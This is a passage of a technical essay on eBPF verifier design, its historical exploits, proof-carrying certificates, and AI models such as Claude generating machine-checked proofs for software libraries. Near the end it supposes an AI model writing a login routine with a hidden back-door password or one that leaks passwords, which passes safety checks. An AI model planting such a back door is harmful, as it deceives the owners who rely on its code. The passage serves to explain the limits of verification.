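The masking instruction clears all but the last three bits, so the verifier can shrink the range to 0 to 7. After the multiplication, the entry starts at most 56 bytes into the table, and the last byte read is at most number 63, which is inside the table. Without the mask, the offset could reach 2,040, and the verifier would reject the program. The known bits also show that the offset is a multiple of 8, which the range alone does not.

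At a conditional branch, the verifier saves its records, follows one path to the end, then returns to check the other. Java's verifier instead merges its records where two paths meet. Checking paths separately is more precise but can take far more work, since twenty branches in a row give more than a million paths. The eBPF verifier therefore skips the rest of a path when it reaches an instruction it has already found safe under conditions at least as broad. For example, if it found the rest of the program safe with r1 anywhere from 0 to 100, it need not check it again with r1 from 5 to 10, provided the other records also match. It rejects any program that would require it to process more than a million instructions.

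### A safe program that fails

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress) one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. To get each trace, it calls a *helper*, a kernel function that eBPF programs may use. The helper takes an address and a maximum length, and returns the number of bytes it wrote.

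If the first trace takes up *u* bytes, the program sets the second to start at byte *u* and limits it to 800 − *u* bytes, so the second trace always ends by byte 800. The verifier records the start and the length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. Both ranges are correct, but because the verifier does not record that a later start means a shorter trace, adding them gives an end as high as 1,600.

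Such rejections are hard to fix. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 of them and found that the error message shows where the verifier stopped, not where it lost the information it needed to accept the program. Changing the compiler version can also make the verifier reject a program it previously accepted, even if the source is unchanged. Documented workarounds include 27 cases in which developers split a program into smaller ones and 22 in which they got the compiler to produce code the verifier would accept.

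### Growth, bugs and the end of unprivileged use

Linux's developers have responded by extending the verifier. At first it accepted only loop-free programs of at most 4,096 instructions. It gained support for function calls in 2018 and for bounded loops in 2019. Supporting another form of loop required 595 lines of code in 2023. By version 6.11, in September 2024, the verifier had more than 22,000 lines, eleven times as many as in 2014.

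A mistake in tracking values can give an attacker control of the kernel. In 2017 Jann Horn of Google found a flaw (CVE-2017-16995) in how the verifier handled an instruction that puts a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register. When a program loaded −1 this way, the verifier recorded all 64 bits as ones, but the processor set the upper 32 to zeros. If the program then compared the register with a 64-bit −1, the verifier treated the two as always equal and did not check the code for the unequal case. They were unequal when the program ran, so the processor executed the unchecked code.

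Manfred Paul, who later broke Chrome's WebAssembly type checking, exploited a subtler error (CVE-2020-8835) at the Pwn2Own contest in 2020. The verifier computed the range of a register's lower 32 bits from only the lower halves of the register's minimum and maximum. If the register lay between 1 and 2³² + 1, both lower halves were 1, so the verifier recorded the register's lower half as exactly 1, even though the register could hold 2. Paul's program extracted the second-lowest bit, which the verifier had recorded as 0 but was actually 1. The program could then multiply that bit by any number to get an offset that the verifier still recorded as 0.

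Both flaws were dangerous because, from 2016, ordinary users could load some kinds of eBPF program, so only the verifier stopped anyone with an account from taking over the machine. Speculative execution added to the danger, because an attacker could use a program that passed the verifier to leak kernel memory. Linux 5.16, released in January 2022, switched off unprivileged loading by default, and the main distributions made similar changes. LWN.net's *Leading items* (May 8, 2025) covers work on adding speculation barriers to programs, which could allow more unprivileged use. For now the verifier, like Java's, mostly checks code from people who already have considerable power over the machine.

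### Is in-kernel verification untenable?

In *Kernel Extension Verification Is Untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argued that the verifier had become a liability. Developers put up with its restrictions but did not get the promised safety, because verified programs could call helpers that the verifier did not analyse. Linux's developers kept adding these helpers, which the paper calls "escape hatches", to get around the verifier's limits.

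The helper `bpf_loop`, for example, can call one of the program's own functions up to 8,388,608 times. If that function also calls `bpf_loop`, the innermost code can run about 70 trillion times, which would take about twenty hours at one nanosecond each. The program does terminate, as the verifier guarantees, but it runs too long for the machine to remain usable.

Java's standard library had the same weakness, and neither a better analysis of the bytecode nor a proof about it would remove the weakness. Jia and colleagues proposed writing extensions in the safe part of Rust, with light run-time checks for whatever the language can't guarantee. Their later system, Rex, does this without a separate verifier. But the kernel receives machine code, so someone has to vouch for the compiler that produced it, which works better for an administrator's own extensions than for a stranger's.

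Other researchers tried to improve static analysis. PREVAIL, a 2019 analyser that Microsoft adopted for its Windows version of eBPF, runs outside the kernel and tracks relations between registers. It uses *zones*, which record limits on the difference between two values, such as the distance from a pointer to the end of a packet. Zones alone would not be enough to verify the stack-trace program, which depends on a sum. Richer methods can express sums, but they are slower and need more code. Anyone who relies on PREVAIL must trust it in place of the kernel's verifier.

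Agni, a tool from Rutgers University, checks the verifier's own rules. Suppose the verifier has recorded a set of possible values *A* for one register and *B* for another, and computes a set *C* for their sum. The rule is sound if

*x* ∈ *A* and *y* ∈ *B* together imply *x* + *y* ∈ *C*

for all *x* and *y* and all sets the verifier can record. Agni translates the kernel's C code into logic and has an automated solver look for a counterexample. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) report on four years of this work. They found that some rules were unsound on their own, and that a later step shared by all the rules corrected the results. The verifier was sound in those cases, but a developer who changed the shared step could easily have broken it.

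According to Cai and colleagues, Linux's developers now run Agni as part of their routine testing of the verifier. Agni covers the range rules, so it would cover errors like the one Paul exploited, but it doesn't cover the code that decides which paths to skip. Google found a serious flaw in that code (CVE-2023-2163) by random testing. *Leading items*, in LWN.net's edition of May 29, 2025, mentions a plan to extend Agni to that code.

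*Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) enforces the verifier's approximations while the program runs. If the verifier wrongly records an offset as 0, an attacker can no longer use the error to reach other memory. The prototype reduced the trusted code by a factor of 4.5 and slowed programs by 1.2 per cent on average. The method defends against a verifier that accepts unsafe programs, but it doesn't help developers when the verifier rejects safe ones.

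### A proof when the analysis fails

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su took on the rejected programs in *Prove It to the Kernel*, which won a best-paper award at the 2025 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP). Their system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), keeps the verifier and asks for a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program. The work then goes back and forth between the kernel and a loader outside it:

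1. The kernel traces back through the path to find the instructions that produced the troublesome value.
2. It goes through those instructions again, recording exact expressions instead of ranges.
3. It builds a formula stating that the program follows this path and the safety check fails.
4. The loader passes the formula to cvc5, an automated solver, which tries to prove that no values can make it true.
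5. The kernel checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the verifier corrects its records and carries on.

For the stack-trace program, the formula is 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) > 800, which no value of *u* satisfies. The proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, most of which deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

BCF can also prove that a program never takes a given path. *bpf: Introduce Proof-Based Verifier Enhancement* (Sun, 2025) gives a nine-instruction program in which a register can hold only 0 or −134. The verifier tracks the register's range and known bits, which also allow −136, so it followed a branch for that value and found an error there. The solver's proof that the branch is impossible had 715 steps and took up 17,244 bytes, far more than the program.

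With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79 per cent) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. In later tests by Cai and colleagues, checking took 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6 per cent of the proofs. The kernel does not have to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code. It does have to trust the proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules, and the new code that builds the formulas. Sun's first set of patches changed about 1,400 lines of the verifier to build the formulas and for related work.

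The 79 per cent is a poor guide to how often ordinary programs would benefit. Sun explained that the 512 came from a collection of 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source programs with different settings. All had failed the ordinary verifier. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), who maintains eBPF in Linux, noticed that many of the failures looked alike and asked which gaps in the verifier they revealed. If a few patterns accounted for most of the failures, Linux developers could perhaps change the verifier to handle those patterns directly.

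In reply, Sun listed cases that small changes would not easily fix. In one, a program copied r8 to r1, kept only the lower 32 bits of the copy, and continued only if that value was at most 499. It later used the lowest nine bits of r8 as an offset into a 501-byte area. The offset could not exceed 499, but the verifier had recorded that limit only for r1, so it assumed the offset could be as high as 511 and rejected the program.

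### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

BCF's security depends on its checker, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker while writing a formal description of it. For two kinds of proof step, the checker accepted any equation the producer supplied without checking it. Proofs from honest producers often used these steps, including once in the 33-step proof above. Other bugs made the checker access memory incorrectly, in one case by writing past the end of an array.

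One of the unsound rules concerned the comparison of two products, *y* × *a* < *x* × *a*. According to the rule, this is true exactly when three conditions hold:

- *y* and *x* differ
- *a* is not zero
- *y* < *x* if *a* is positive, and *y* > *x* if *a* is negative

This is correct for ordinary whole numbers. But in signed 8-bit arithmetic, where values run from −128 to 127, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128. With *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the left side is true (−128 < 0) but the right side is false (64 is not less than 0).

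Cai and colleagues turned this contradiction into a 13-step certificate that "refuted" any formula, and BCF's checker accepted it. In their tests, a running kernel also accepted forged certificates. Necula and Lee had warned in 1996 of the same kind of mistake, an arithmetic rule that fails when numbers wrap around.

Sun had tested the checker on proofs from cvc5, and tools that detect memory errors had found none. But cvc5 does not generate proofs meant to deceive the kernel. The checker's short code and simple rules did not guarantee safety. It had thirteen bugs in about 5,000 lines, or roughly one per 400 lines, though not all of them let in unsafe programs.

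BCF's checker was small enough to replace with a proved one, Keel, which has about 6,600 lines of C. Cai and colleagues proved in Lean that Keel accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula. They also proved that it never misuses memory, and that the time and memory it needs grow no faster than its input, so a hostile certificate cannot tie up the kernel. The proofs linking the C code to its specification and bounding its running time come to more than 65,000 lines. In tests on the 1,588 files, Keel and BCF's checker led to the same verdicts, with 1,226 accepted and 362 rejected, and Keel took less time overall.

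Keel's theorem takes the formula Keel receives as given. If the kernel builds a formula that leaves out a way for the program to misbehave, Keel will correctly accept a proof that doesn't rule out that misbehavior. The verifier also still checks whatever it doesn't request a proof for, so any unsound rule in it remains exploitable.

### What Linux has adopted

Linux does not appear to have adopted proof certificates. Sun submitted BCF to the kernel developers in November 2025 as a request for comments, and Starovoitov's reply a week later began, "This is not a review yet." In November 2026, Cai and colleagues were still applying BCF's patches to a test version of Linux 6.19 themselves, and hoped that kernel developers would adopt Keel. Agni has had more practical influence. It checks code already in the kernel, so adopting it required no change to what the kernel trusts.

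Earlier attempts went further than BCF but were no more successful. ExoBPF, presented in 2021, would have had producers send complete proofs to a checker based on Lean. The proofs were very large, and the project ended. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, has programmers annotate their C code, which a special compiler then turns into annotated bytecode for a small checker. This can handle programs that no automatic analysis would, but it brings back the manual work that discouraged producers in the 1990s.

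BCF avoids most of that work. Programs that pass the ordinary verifier need no proof, and the solver automatically generates proofs for the others. The kernel also already enforces a policy, and developers have programs that it wrongly rejects. Proof-carrying code had neither advantage in 1998. However, BCF increases the total amount of trusted code, because it adds a checker and keeps the large analyser. It could reduce that total in the long run only if it let developers remove parts of the verifier or stop extending it.

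*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes replacing the kernel's analysis altogether. A tool outside the kernel would find loop invariants and relations between registers, and a checker inside the kernel would only confirm them. The kernel would no longer have to follow a loop repeatedly or search for facts that the compiler may already have known. Fink's team at the Technical University of Munich has a prototype for a subset of eBPF. In a proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, the team asked kernel developers whether the idea was plausible.

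Fink identifies the safety policy as the central difficulty. The verifier's 22,000 lines contain both a method for finding proofs and the rules for what each helper may receive, which kernel objects a program must release and what each kind of program may access. These rules change as the kernel does. A proof checker needs the same rules in a form that outside tools can use. Somebody would have to write them down and keep them correct with every release, and a mistake in them would let an unsafe program through with a valid proof.

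## AI models write the proofs, 2024 to 2026

Until recently, a person had to write the proof whenever a policy went beyond what a compiler or an automated solver could handle. The work was slow even for specialists. The proof of the seL4 kernel was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. The seL4 team found that its engineers spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation combined (cited in Langley 2026, *We have proof automation now*).

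Language models have since taken over much of this work. They showed their ability first in mathematics. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2025 three systems reached gold, one of them with solutions checked by the proof assistant Lean. Software proofs took a little longer. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager" to guide it through the whole job. By late 2026, Anthropic had used Claude to produce proofs about 123 existing software libraries in a few weeks.

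### Propose, check, repair

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the user states a theorem and then writes a script of commands, each of which reduces the current goal to simpler ones. A model works much as a person would:

1. The model reads the theorem and the definitions it depends on, and drafts a script, often with gaps to fill in later.
2. The proof assistant runs the script. If a command fails, it reports the error, the facts established so far and the goal that remains.
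3. The model uses the report to correct the command, add an intermediate result or try another approach.
4. They repeat this until no gaps remain and the proof kernel, the small core of the proof assistant, accepts every step.

For example, a model proving the safety of the earlier routine that reads a packet eight bytes at a time might first propose the invariant *i* ≤ *n*. The proof assistant would stop at the read and display the unproved goal, *i* + 8 ≤ *n*. If the model works out what is missing, it can add "*i* is a multiple of 8" to the invariant, which was beyond Necula and Lee's prover. It then has to prove that 0 is a multiple of 8, and that *i* + 8 is one whenever *i* is, which takes a line or two.

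The quality of the error report affects how well this works. In one experiment, an agent built a RISC-V interpreter with a machine-checked core in Rocq, without human help. When the researchers replaced Rocq with Dafny, a language that passes its proof goals to an automated solver, the agent failed to finish under the same 30-minute configuration. They attributed the difference to the fact that Rocq displays the exact goal at the point of failure. Langley has a related complaint, that such solvers can run for hours without any sign of whether they will finish.

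The amount of human help varies a good deal. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a proof that one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler for functional languages, preserves the meaning of programs. The paper's author had tried to write the proof years earlier and set it aside as too long. In February 2026, Claude Code wrote the proof, 7,800 lines of Rocq, in about four days. The author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

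The author wrote none of the proof script and sometimes left the agent working overnight. But the author did choose which part to tackle next and, in a few places where the agent got stuck, worked out the argument and explained it in English. The first prompt also told the agent to adapt a published proof about a similar compiler stage. The experiment is good evidence that a model can do months of detailed work, but weaker evidence that it can find a new proof technique.

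In *lf-lean*, a report by the formal-methods company Theorem, models worked with less guidance. They translated the 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original, except for six hard statements that the researchers solved themselves in about 15 hours. The models handled 97 per cent of the statements with no help. The remaining 39 were those six and the 33 others that they blocked. The researchers estimated that the whole task would have taken people 2.75 years of work.

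The models failed whenever they attempted a statement together with more than nine others it depended on. The researchers therefore had them build on statements already translated and proved, so that each task added only one new piece. A textbook suits this approach because its author has already arranged the material in small steps, which is seldom true of existing software.

### 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with Theorem, applied the method to ordinary software libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short routine that passes the input to part of the library.

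A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem about every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each theorem says the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold at some point in the program. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that this gives back the original, the theorem covers correct results as well as memory safety.

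Claude proved this property for 239 entry points. The property came from existing tests, so Claude did not choose what to prove. This resembles the division of labour in proof-carrying code.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, that would take about 18,000 person-years. The comparison favors the AI, because the AI did not need to keep its proofs short and a person might have found much shorter ones. Even so, fifteen people signed Anthropic's report, and the work took weeks.

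Attempts to write proofs also exposed bugs. If a library can crash, the theorem is false and no proof exists, so an attempt to prove it eventually reaches a goal that is false for some input. Langley remembers spending hours on a proof before discovering that the goal was false, but that discovery is useful to someone looking for bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, reports hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. They included a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found, and the theorem can be true only of the patched versions of those libraries.

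Claude could not prove some of the entry points in the study. Anthropic is publishing specifications for these, proofs for the entry points that needed no code changes, and the trusted components it had not yet released. It has invited others to check the results. Each proof covers one entry point, so a library may still have bugs in functions that its fuzz tests never call.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code also generates proofs about compiled code, according to TWiT.tv's podcast summary *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026). The podcast's presenter expects the system to make cryptographic libraries verifiable.

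### Larger programs and much larger proofs

The largest of Necula and Lee's filters in 1996 had 47 instructions. The binary in OpenNET has 18,000, nearly 400 times as many, and its proof is about 600,000 lines long. The certifying compilers that followed proof-carrying code also handled large programs, but they relied on a type-safe source language such as Java. C is not type-safe, so Claude had to work out for itself why each memory access was safe.

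The new theorems also rule out attacks that the earlier systems allow. Necula and Lee's policy, Native Client and WebAssembly all let a program corrupt its own data. In one case, a malicious image made a WebAssembly module overwrite its own text. A proof that no input causes a memory-safety error excludes this kind of attack, at least through the entry point that the proof covers. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

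Proofs have grown much larger relative to the code they certify. In 1996 a proof was about three times the size of the code. The new proofs have about 33 lines for each instruction. A RISC-V instruction normally takes up two or four bytes, so even if a line of proof averages only 20 characters, the proof is more than 150 times the size of the code. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Necula and Lee measured a compact binary encoding and a Rocq script is readable text, but the gap is too wide for the encoding alone to explain.

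Proof size matters more for mobile code than for a company that checks a proof once on its own machines, because every consumer of mobile code has to receive the proof and check it before running the program. Necula and Lee's kernel needed about a millisecond to check a proof. A consumer of one of the new proofs would have to process 600,000 lines, and Langley warns that complicated proofs can make a checker use vast amounts of memory. Necula's oracle strings made proofs of type safety much smaller, but nobody has yet done the same for the new proofs.

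The people who wrote the libraries were also honest, and Anthropic and Theorem wanted to find and exclude accidental bugs. The same kind of certificate could work for a stranger's program, provided the checker and its model of the machine hold up against a deliberately deceptive producer.

### Taking the compiler out

A proof about source code does not rule out errors that the compiler introduces later, as Cranelift did when compiling valid WebAssembly modules. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving theorems about the compiled RISC-V instructions. If a compiler error can cause a crash, the theorem about the compiled code is false and the proof fails, so the consumer does not have to trust the compiler.

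*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing an implementation of zlib written and verified in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on and which the proof did not cover. A theorem about the whole binary would have to cover the runtime, because the runtime's instructions are part of the program that runs.

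Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, worked from source code instead. Their agents rewrote functions of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, from C into Lean and proved theorems about the copies. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed it. This produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. This method is effective at finding bugs, but a consumer who wanted a guarantee would have to trust that the copy matches the C on untested inputs and that the C compiler is correct.

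Binary proofs have their own gap because they depend on a model of the machine. Anthropic and Theorem's machine model covers a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget and a description of how Linux responds to the program's requests, or system calls. The program is statically linked, meaning it contains its own copy of the C library instead of loading one at startup. If the machine model is wrong about an instruction, as RockSalt's was at first, or about a system call, the theorem may not hold on a real computer.

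Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different C library, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the theorem does not cover the binary on their machines. The proof still gives some assurance about the source code, but only if users trust both compilers to have treated it the same way, which puts the compiler back among the things they must trust.

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 therefore worked on verifying x86 binaries. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a Lean proof about a complete run of a Linux program, from when the kernel starts it until it exits. The program includes glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

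Much of the difficulty comes from code the programmer never sees. Before the program's own code begins, glibc uses `strcmp` to compare two pieces of text. In musl, the smaller C library in Anthropic and Theorem's programs, `strcmp` compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four branches. On the processor that Zellic used, glibc uses a hand-optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. It might use another version on a different processor, so the theorem assumes the one Zellic used. The theorem also assumes that the kernel grants every request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The program may crash while glibc is starting up, but every run that gets past startup ends as the theorem specifies.

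The project began in mid-September 2026 and published this result on October 30. Leip describes the work as a combination of frontier models and expert human guidance. Even with that guidance, six weeks is a short time to model a large part of x86 and prove anything about glibc.

Leip argues that the trusted part is manageable because people need to examine the machine model and the proof checker only once, and can then use them for every program. They must also examine the statement proved about each program, but it is much shorter than the proof. Machine models can also become more complete. Researchers at MIT have proved a theorem about the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The theorem covers eight processor cores, interrupts and devices that write directly to memory.

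People who build programs for some blockchain systems already have a practical reason to want an AI model to write both the code and a proof that it is correct. These systems use a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, so that nobody else has to run it again. The cryptographic proof concerns the compiled program, and *evm.asm*, an early experiment in building such programs, points out that a buggy or malicious compiler could make it worthless even if the source code is correct. In the experiment, the programmer therefore writes RISC-V instructions directly, without a compiler, and proves them correct in Lean.

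In a research note from the security company zkSecurity, the author has Claude Code write both the instructions and the proof. This is close to what Necula and Lee proposed, with an AI model as the code producer. The author had wanted to try the technique since reading a paper about it about ten years earlier, but the work of writing the proofs by hand had put them off.

### When the program changes

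Programs change constantly, and a proof about one version may fail on the next even if the behaviour is the same. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They started from 185 small programming tasks in Lean and made five kinds of change that leave a program's results the same. They kept the 458 altered programs that Lean confirmed always gave the same result as the original, then checked the old proofs, unchanged, against the new programs.

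The table gives the percentage of altered programs on which the old proof still worked. People wrote one set of proofs, and three small models that specialise in proving wrote the others.

| Change to the program | People | DeepSeek 7B | Goedel 8B | Goedel 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2.2 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
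| Swap two operands, as in *a* + *b* to *b* + *a* | 18.2 | 54.5 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Reverse a condition and exchange its branches | 66.7 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| All changes | 47.9 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 64.5 |

Moving code into a helper function broke the most proofs. Of the 46 proofs that people wrote, 45 begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. In one task, the function returns the last digit of a number. After the change, its definition is only a call to the helper, so the next command in the proof has nothing to simplify and fails. One model's proof of the same fact still worked because it relied on Lean to expand the call.

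Even on tasks for which both had proofs, the models did better than people by 16 to 20 percentage points. But that comparison covered only 21 to 25 short tasks, and the people had written their proofs to show that the tasks were sound, without later changes in mind. The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026, and none could prove more than about 16 per cent of the tasks in five attempts. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well the proofs in the 123-library study would survive.

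Many of the broken proofs were easy to fix. When moving code into helpers had broken a proof, Mandiga and Li tried to repair it by changing a single name. This fixed 51 of the 54 eligible proofs written by people and 58 of the 85 written by models. A capable model could presumably repair many of the others or write new proofs. Langley expects cheap automation to reduce the need to structure proofs so that they are easy to update, which the seL4 team called proof engineering.

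Proofs about binaries probably need updating more often than proofs about source code. Mandiga and Li changed source code that Lean could reason about directly. A new version of a C compiler can rearrange thousands of instructions even when the source stays the same, and a proof that refers to particular instructions and addresses would have to change too. A producer who ships weekly updates would need a new proof every week, and would therefore depend on whoever supplies the model. The CertiRocq proof's author finds this dependence disconcerting because companies can change the price or withdraw a model at any time.

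### Cheaper proofs, same missing policies

For many programs, producers no longer have to write proofs by hand, which was probably the main obstacle to proof-carrying code. They also don't have to use a type-safe language or a special compiler. Less has changed for consumers, who still need a checker and a machine model they can trust. Linux has not yet adopted even BCF's certificates, which are quick to check.

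Someone also has to decide what the proof should establish. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. The 123-library study avoided this bottleneck by reusing fuzz tests, which exist only because developers had spent years writing them.

Theorem suggests generating specifications automatically for whole classes of task. If a model translates, optimises or reorganises a program, the new version should behave like the old one, and a tool can derive that requirement from the old program. People review the tool once, however many programs it handles. In the textbook project, the tool also checked that each proof established the required theorem and used no unapproved assumptions. The approach needs an existing trusted program for comparison, so it doesn't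 help when a stranger or an AI model supplies a new program and the consumer has to state for the first time what that program must never do.

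## Valid proofs of the wrong property

Suppose an AI model writes the login routine for a company's server. The routine lets users in if the password they type matches the one stored for them, but it also lets in anyone who types a secret password that the company doesn't know about. The routine touches only its own memory, never crashes and always finishes. Java's verifier, WebAssembly's validator and a checker for Necula and Lee's proofs would all correctly accept such a routine, because it breaks none of their rules.

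To exclude the secret password, a policy has to describe what the routine should do. *Functional correctness* means that, for every input, a program gives the result its specification requires. Here the specification could be that the routine accepts a password if and only if it is the one stored for that user. The "if" half guarantees that nobody with the right password gets locked out, but the routine with the secret password satisfies it too. The "only if" half rules the secret password out. A certificate for the "if" half alone would therefore not show that the routine rejects every other password, which is what the company most needed to know.

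A routine can also give the right answer every time and still do harm. Suppose another version accepts only correct passwords but copies each one to a file that anyone can read. Ruling it out requires an *information-flow* policy, which limits what an observer can learn. A strict policy, under which secrets cannot affect anything an observer sees, would reject every login routine, because refusing a guess reveals that the guess is wrong. The policy has to let an observer learn whether a guess was right, but nothing else about the stored password. The routine with the secret password satisfies this policy, because letting an intruder in reveals nothing about anyone's stored password.

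| Policy | Routine with a secret extra password | Routine that copies passwords to a public file |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | accepts | accepts |
| Functional correctness of the result | rejects | accepts |
| An observer learns only whether the guess was right | accepts | rejects |

No policy of this kind can capture intent. If the company had asked for a recovery password in case its administrator got locked out, the code would be identical. Whether the extra password is a back door depends on what the owner wanted, and a checker can use that only if somebody writes it down. The specification also has to cover enough of the system. If the model wrote the program that sets up accounts too, it could create an extra account there, and a correct login routine would admit anyone who had that account's password.

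### When the producer writes the specification

In proof-carrying code, the consumer wrote the policy, so a hostile producer could not change what had to be proved. Many AI pipelines instead ask one model to write the specification, the program and the proof from an English description. The proof checker still works correctly, but it confirms only that the program satisfies the model's own specification.

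Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI systems that translate informal mathematics into Lean. The test included a deliberately false step, which said that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One system translated the step but made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and an impossible assumption implies anything, so the false statement had a valid proof. Necula and Lee's false arithmetic axiom had the same effect, but that flaw was in the consumer's own rules, whereas Lean's rules are sound and the flaw is in the theorem. A program's specification has the same flaw if no input can meet its precondition, because every claim about the program's behaviour under that precondition is then true.

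In that test, every specially trained translator made such silent corrections, and those best at translating correct statements made them most often. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of an agent's graduate-level statements, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. A specification can also describe the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification printed in the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

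### What "verified" meant on three benchmarks

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much Dafny had proved about the programs it verified. A Dafny programmer uses an `ensures` clause to state what a method must achieve, and Dafny tries to prove whatever the clause states. Without the clause, Dafny still checks such things as whether the method finishes, but it proves nothing about the result.

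Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose a separate specification file defines a condition called MaxCorrect, but the method has no `ensures` clause. Dafny accepts the method whatever number it returns, because nothing requires the result to satisfy MaxCorrect. Now suppose the method has an `ensures` clause that requires MaxCorrect, but the file defines MaxCorrect as "the result is at least 0". A method that always returns 0 then has a valid proof, even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

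In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the correct specification for the same task, which requires that the result is in the list and that no element is larger than the result. The table shows which results each specification allows for [5, 3, 7].

| Specification | 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| result is at least 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
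| result is in the list | no | allowed | allowed | no |
| no element is larger | no | no | allowed | allowed |
| both of the last two | no | no | allowed | no |

"At least 0" is also too strict for some lists. The largest number in [−3, −1] is −1, so a correct method would fail this requirement.

Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for three sets of short programming exercises, using a pipeline that Yue Li and two co-authors had published in 2025. They recorded three levels of quality. The lowest requires that Dafny accept the program. The next also requires at least one `ensures` clause, and the highest requires that a clause refer to a condition or function that the specification file defines by name.

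| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a clause tied to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The model was following its prompt, which included an example copied from the 2025 paper. The example had no `ensures` clause. Instead, it had a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting only the acceptance rate, and they do not fault the pipeline. On HumanEval, 92.6 per cent of the programs passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so the typical product was a working program with a certificate that did not cover its results.

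The bottom row of the table is easy to misread because, as Vempaty and colleagues caution, a missing reference to the specification file does not by itself make a proof empty. A method that doubles a number might guarantee directly that its result equals 2 × *x*. That is a complete specification, but it would not count at the highest level because it doesn't refer to anything in the specification file. A guarantee that used a named condition from that file would count even if the condition were defined as "true". The middle row is firmer evidence of vacuous certificates, because roughly nine in ten accepted programs guaranteed nothing about their results.

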